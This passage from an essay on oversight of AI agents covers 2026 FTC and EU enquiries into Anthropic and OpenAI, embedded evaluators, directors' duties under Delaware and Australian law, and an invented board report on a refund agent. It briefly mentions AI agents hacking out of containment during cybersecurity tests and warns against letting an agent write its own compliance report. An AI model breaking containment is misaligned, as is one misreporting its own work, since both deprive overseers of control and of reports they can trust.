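A finding should be specific enough for the bank to check and correct. "200 refunds on 11 and 12 August came from a configuration that nobody had approved" meets that standard, whereas "Version control needs improvement" gives the bank little to fix. The finding should also name the cause, the person responsible for the repair and a deadline. If a lost log makes it impossible to tell whether a refund came from the approved version, the supervisor shouldn't count that refund as a pass. After the repair, the supervisor draws a new sample.

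### Enquiries in 2026

The most prominent investigations of AI agents in 2026 concern developers and began before most of the AI Act's evidence duties applied. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

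The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a law about AI logs. If a company tells customers that a person approves every payment, the FTC can ask for records relevant to that claim. But it can obtain only records that exist, and a general consumer protection law doesn't require a company to put a fingerprint in each action record.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). The questions followed the companies' disclosures about the break-ins during their cybersecurity tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August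 2026, although the rules for high-risk systems were postponed. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

None of this is a finding that either company broke the law. A subpoena shows that an agency wants evidence, and a formal investigation would show that the Commission considers the matter serious enough to pursue. The dispute over research could matter for audit trails whatever the outcome. If the exemption covers internal tests, regulators may have the weakest claim to records from the testing period, when a developer knows least about what its agent will do.

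### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
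| Access | Similar to an employee's; other evaluators get less | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's rights | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. A bank examiner's powers come from law, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to fix a problem. METR has the access that Anthropic agreed to give it, and it can apply pressure mainly by publishing its findings.

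On these terms, METR's right to publish about Anthropic looks somewhat stronger than the assessors' rights at OpenAI, because a delay can matter as much as a redaction. A report on a faulty model is far less useful to a deployer after the provider has retired the model. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of using four organisations with different methods, so one may notice what another misses. Much depends on how often the companies redact or delay reports, so it would help if each report stated how many passages the company had removed and how long it had delayed publication.

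Embedded assessors could also confirm for deployers that the model answering their requests is the one described in the provider's safety report. An assessor with an employee's access could compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights on the servers, and do so again at unannounced times. A short public statement of the result would disclose no trade secrets, and bank supervisors in any country could use it.

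### Can supervisors use what they collect?

In October 2025, many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI risks and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). But in a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by TechInformed, 52% of industry respondents were already adopting agentic AI (29% were only running pilots).

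The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI. But few people can judge whether a test of an agent was adequate, and AI companies can pay them much more than a public authority can.

The amount of reading should be manageable. If tracing one refund takes half an hour, a sample of 60 takes about four working days, and a program can compare the fingerprints for the rest. Supervisors could also use language models to read the logs, within the limits found in the *Hearsay* experiments. Deciding what a difference means is the hard part. For example, a supervisor may have to judge whether 300 test cases were enough to justify a new model.

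Supervisors can bring in some of this skill from outside. In Britain, financial regulators can order a firm to pay for a report by an expert whom the regulator has approved or appointed. Supervisors can also make the firm trace the agent's actions to the approved version, then check a sample of that work themselves. Both methods work only if somebody at the authority knows enough to write the questions and notice a weak answer.

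Supervisors can also collect records from many firms, which no bank can do. Stephen T, in another response to the FSB's consultation, points out that agent activity may look low-risk to each institution but be high-risk in aggregate. His example is fraud, but the same reasoning applies to changes in a rented model. If one bank's agent starts refusing more refunds on 14 May, the bank may reasonably suspect that its customers have changed, but if eleven banks renting the same model see refusals rise that day, the supplier is a much more likely cause. To spot this, the supervisor needs every bank to report the model's identifier, the access route and the date of the shift in the same format.

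## What should a board ask for, and what can it conclude?

A supervisor may review a company's agent only once every few years, but the company's board can suspend it at the next board meeting. Directors can't read thousands of action records before they decide, and the law doesn't expect them to. They need a short report on whether the agent is still the approved version, and good reason to believe that report.

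### The oversight duty in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts' rulings on directors matter well beyond the state. Directors' main oversight duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid for patient referrals without the board's knowledge. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that a board should make a good-faith judgement that the company's reporting system will bring it the right information in time, and that how detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgement.

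Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, where Justice Holland (2006) explained that directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. They must have either utterly failed to set up any reporting system or set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, and a company's charter can excuse directors from personally paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The claim against the directors still failed because the board had a compliance programme and received periodic reports on it.

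In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for failing to oversee food safety. Three customers had died in a listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and managers gave the board favourable information but not important reports of problems. The directors answered that the company followed food regulations and that inspectors visited regularly. The court held that this showed only that management was meeting routine requirements. A court might say the same to a board whose only evidence about a high-risk agent is its EU conformity assessment.

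In March 2026, the case became the first Caremark claim to go to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still called a win for the directors highly probable. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that claims against the directors and officers of the drug company Teligent largely survived a motion to dismiss in 2025. Officers can therefore face oversight claims too.

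Boards that do receive reports are in a much better position. In August 2026, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Boeing's directors had ignored warnings before a door plug blew out of an airliner in flight. The shareholders argued that the many reports on manufacturing problems were themselves a warning. The court instead accepted Boeing's point that warnings lose their meaning if every report counts as one. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) conclude from the case that boards should keep records of what they were told and how they followed up. Their firm represents Boeing, but the advice is sensible.

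*How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) examines how courts are likely to apply the same principles to AI and notes that opaque systems are harder to monitor. The duty concerns a company's central compliance risks. An agent that decides loan applications for a lender could easily be one, while an agent that pays small refunds for an online shop probably isn't.

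### Care and diligence in Australia

Australian directors face a stricter standard, because section 180 of the Corporations Act requires the care and diligence of a reasonable person, and a regulator can sue for a penalty without proving bad faith. In the leading recent case, *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the casino company Star Entertainment had let customers use Chinese debit cards for gambling, which the card company prohibited, and had given its bank misleading statements about it. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the chief executive and the general counsel failed to report those statements to the board. The court found that both had breached their duties but that the non-executive directors had not. It later fined the chief executive A$700,000, with a six-year disqualification, and the general counsel A$400,000, with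 a seven-year disqualification (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026).

According to *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), directors may generally trust management's information without verifying it, unless they know, or should know, something that makes this unreasonable. The Act presumes that relying on a competent employee's information was reasonable if the director did so in good faith and after an independent assessment. Directors can delegate their powers only to a person, so a board couldn't let an AI system decide whether an agent needs a new approval.

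The Star directors had complained about the length of their board papers. The court was unsympathetic, and held that a board must control the information it receives. In a later lecture, *All the Right Notes* (Lee, 2026), the judge said the directors had plenty of information but had trouble staying focused on what mattered. The lecture describes board packs with summaries, longer summaries of the summaries, and appendices. A 90-page pack on one agent would make it even harder for directors to stay focused.

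Delaware requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor central compliance risks, and Australia requires them to take reasonable care. These general duties do not require a configuration fingerprint, a traceability figure or a quarterly report on each agent. The rest of this section describes recommended practice, although a court might take it into account when deciding what a reasonable director would have done.

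### What the board decides

The board should approve an agent's purpose, its limits and the threshold for coming back to the board. Management chooses the model, writes the instructions, runs the tests, signs off smaller changes and keeps the audit trail. The board of the online shop in the earlier refund example might pass this resolution:

- **Purpose:** the agent may pay refunds for returned goods. Above €200 it may only recommend a refund, and a member of staff decides.
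- **Limits:** the agent may pay €100,000 a month in total and get the amount wrong in at most 1% of cases.
- **Return to the board:** management must come back before it raises a limit, gives the agent a new kind of action or lets other decisions depend on its output. It must also come back if an unapproved configuration has run or the agent may have exceeded the 1%.

The head of customer service can then issue approvals such as A-17 within those terms. A new model that passes its tests doesn't need the board's approval, but the next report should mention it. If directors had to approve every prompt edit, they would soon do so as quickly as Kadaboina's users accepted terms of service. Small companies may want one resolution like this for all their low-risk agents, and large ones will need to reserve the board's time for agents that could do serious damage.

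### Who checks management's figures?

The team that runs the agent has an obvious interest in a good report, so other people need to check it.

The **risk function** is the department that sets risk standards and challenges the teams that take the risks. It should agree the pass marks before testing starts, and question changes that management has classed as minor. **Internal audit** is independent of the risk function and those teams, and usually reports to the board's audit committee. It should get the payment company's list directly, trace a sample of refunds to their approvals, and check whether the risk function's challenges ever changed anything. It shouldn't design the controls, because it would then be auditing its own work.

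ISACA, the association of IT auditors, published advice in 2026 on the minimum evidence needed to approve an agent. It recommends tracing one completed job back to the original human request, and monitoring what the agent does as well as what it is permitted to do. In its example, an agent authorised to draft replies to support tickets also looks up customers' purchases and bills, which its credentials allow but nobody approved. For agents that affect things like financial reporting or customer data, ISACA also recommends periodic tests of whether controls worked in practice and a procedure for reporting serious failures.

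An outside assurance provider can give a conclusion to people who don't want to rely on the company's staff. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial information, and it has two levels of assurance.

In a **reasonable assurance** engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, for example "in our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." In a **limited assurance** engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

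Suppose the shop states that 4,500 of its 5,472 refunds came from a configuration with a valid approval. For limited assurance, a practitioner might interview staff, review how they matched the records and trace a few refunds. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably also test the software that writes the fingerprints, confirm the payment list with the payment company and trace a larger sample. Neither level guarantees that the statement is correct. A board that gets a limited conclusion should read the summary of the work, because "nothing came to our attention" is weak evidence if the practitioner did little checking.

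The level of assurance also applies only to the statement tested, so reasonable assurance that the approvals exist doesn't cover whether the agent pays the right amounts. Zhao and colleagues note that the practitioner needs criteria to test against, so a board can't buy assurance that its agent is "safe" until it defines the term.

### A one-page report on the refund agent

This invented report continues the refund example. The shop replaced the agent's model on 9 June without approval, and the head of customer service approved the new configuration, c47e, on 25 June.

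**Refund agent: report to the board, April to June 2026**

| Item | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | c47e, approved 25 June | Register of approvals |
| Changes this quarter | Prompt edit on 14 April, approved 13 April. New model on 9 June, approved 16 days late. | Change register |
| Refunds traceable to an approval in force at the time | 4,500 of 5,472 (82.2%). An unapproved configuration paid 960. | Payment company's list, matched to action records |
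| Unreconciled refunds | 12, worth €1,900. The payment company lists them, but the shop has no action record. | Same |
| Wrong amount in tests | 7 of 1,000 cases (0.7%; 95% interval 0.3% to 1.4%). In March: 5 of 1,000. Limit: 1%. | Risk function, 24 June |
| Role | Above €200, staff accepted 398 of 400 recommendations (99.5%), compared with 92% in the March trial. Since 11 May, the fraud team has also used the agent's refusals to block customers' accounts. | Staff decisions; survey of departments |
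| Exceptions | The June model change. Staff checked 100 of the 960 refunds and found one error. | Internal audit |
| Decision requested | Let the agent continue with the €200 limit until 31 December. | Head of customer service |

### How each line could mislead

**Approved version.** This line describes the end of the quarter, so on its own it would hide the 16 days in June when nobody had approved the running configuration. The fingerprint also can't show whether the provider changed the model but kept its name.

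**Changes.** In a simple count of changes, a prompt edit counts as much as a new model. An empty list could mean that nothing changed, but it could also mean that the shop's systems missed a change or that the change happened on the provider's servers.

If management counted the late approval as covering the earlier refunds, the share of refunds traceable to an approved version would rise from 82.2% to 99.8%. If it also took the total from the agent's own records, which omit 12 refunds, the share would be 100%. The board should therefore ask where the total came from and whether each approval was in force when the agent paid. Auditors similarly distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). The board should also ask for the share by value, because a percentage based on the number of refunds can hide a few large payments.

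The twelve unreconciled refunds are a small share of the 5,472, but they average about €158, compared with €45 for the agent's usual refund. They could come from a logging fault or from somebody using the agent's account. The count also depends on the matching rule. If staff match only by amount and date, an unrecorded €40 refund can be matched to the record of a different one.

**Test results.** The 0.7% failure rate is below the 1% limit, but the interval extends to 1.4%, so the tests haven't shown that the agent complies. At the same failure rate, testers would need more than 4,000 cases to bring the whole interval below the limit. The small rise since March could easily be chance. If the test cases are easier than real requests, the interval is too optimistic, and adding more cases of the same kind won't correct it.

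If staff accept 99.5% of the agent's recommendations, the recommendations may be excellent or staff may have stopped checking them. Internal audit can find out by adding 20 recommendations with obvious mistakes to the queue, with payment switched off, and counting how many the staff catch.

**Exceptions.** The list contains only the problems somebody found, so a department that doesn't look for them will have a short list. One error in a sample of 100 refunds is also consistent with about 50 errors among all 960.

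In its request for a decision, management offers only one option, the convenient one. Based on this evidence, I expect a careful board would ask for alternatives.

The board could lower the limit to €100 until the larger test is finished, require the release system to block any configuration without an approval, and stop the fraud team from using the refusals until somebody has assessed that use.

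### When the approval is valid but the role has changed

The fraud team's use of the agent is an example of a problem that Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, described on the Oxford Business Law Blog in July 2026. A system can keep its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes. Erpenbach gives three examples:

- People defer to a tool that was meant to support their decisions, until its output is in effect the decision.
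- Staff start using a model approved for summarising documents to rank or screen them.
- A provider's routine update changes how a system behaves, but the company's process still points to the original approval.

Erpenbach wants companies to keep their process controls and add a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when they approved it. At each review, the board should ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether its role has changed since approval.

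A defender of process controls could reply that these are examples of bad controls. If the approval states a narrow purpose, ranking documents breaches it, and a good action record will show that the agent ranked them. Scheduled tests can catch the provider's update. The proposed review is itself a process control, and busy managers could tick "role unchanged" every quarter without checking.

This reply works well for the second and third examples but less well for the first. When staff stop questioning the agent's recommendations, its configuration, tool calls and test results can all stay the same, because the change is in what people do with the output. These records can also stay the same when the fraud team uses the agent's refusals, since the agent was already producing them. Evidence of such changes has to come from staff decisions and from the departments that use the output. In the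 sample report, only the role line would show them.

Erpenbach offers no real cases or figures, so it is unclear how often roles change in this way. But the check takes little time, because the shop already records what staff decide and would only need to ask each department once a quarter whether it uses the agent's output.

### Will boards sign off records they can't assess?

In a 2025 PwC survey of 638 American directors, cited by Bell, 38% believed that their boards didn't get enough education on AI developments, and only 35% said that their boards had made AI part of their oversight. The survey is more than a year old, and it measured directors' opinions of their boards, not their ability to judge a test report. Some guidance for directors, including *AI and board reporting* from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, is mainly about how they use AI themselves rather than how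 they oversee it. It reports that some directors are trying AI informally while their boards lag behind.

Management may be poorly prepared too. ISACA cites a survey of 383 IT and security professionals in which fewer than a quarter of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. A security company that had an interest in a worrying result commissioned the survey.

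The objection is therefore serious, and the law only partly answers it. In *Marchand*, the court looked at whether the board had tried to set up a monitoring system, not at how well it worked. A Delaware board could probably protect itself by receiving a report every quarter, discussing it and keeping minutes, even if nobody at the meeting understood the report, but this would do little for the shop's customers.

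Most of the sample report requires no knowledge of how a language model works. A director who can read accounts can ask why 12 payments have no record, or why an approval came 16 days after the change. Bell doubts that a director can independently assess advice from an AI system whose reasoning nobody can see. The traceability figures are easier to assess because they come from payment lists and registers that people can check. This is one reason an ordinary program should calculate them and the agent should never write its own report. Bell also suggests that boards require management to disclose any use of AI in preparing board papers and explain how staff verified the results.

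Directors can test the report, and non-specialists would learn more from doing so than from reading more documentation. They can pick a refund from the payment company's list and have staff trace it to its approval during the meeting. They can also ask internal audit to make an unapproved change in a test copy of the agent, without warning the team that runs it, and see whether the change appears in the next report.

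The test results are harder to judge, since someone has to know whether the 1,000 cases resemble real requests. A board without that expertise can rely on the risk function or hire an adviser, provided whoever judges the results is competent and didn't build the agent. If the board can't find anyone suitable, it should restrict the agent to actions whose worst outcome the board understands, such as refunds of up to €50 with a monthly cap enforced by the payment system.
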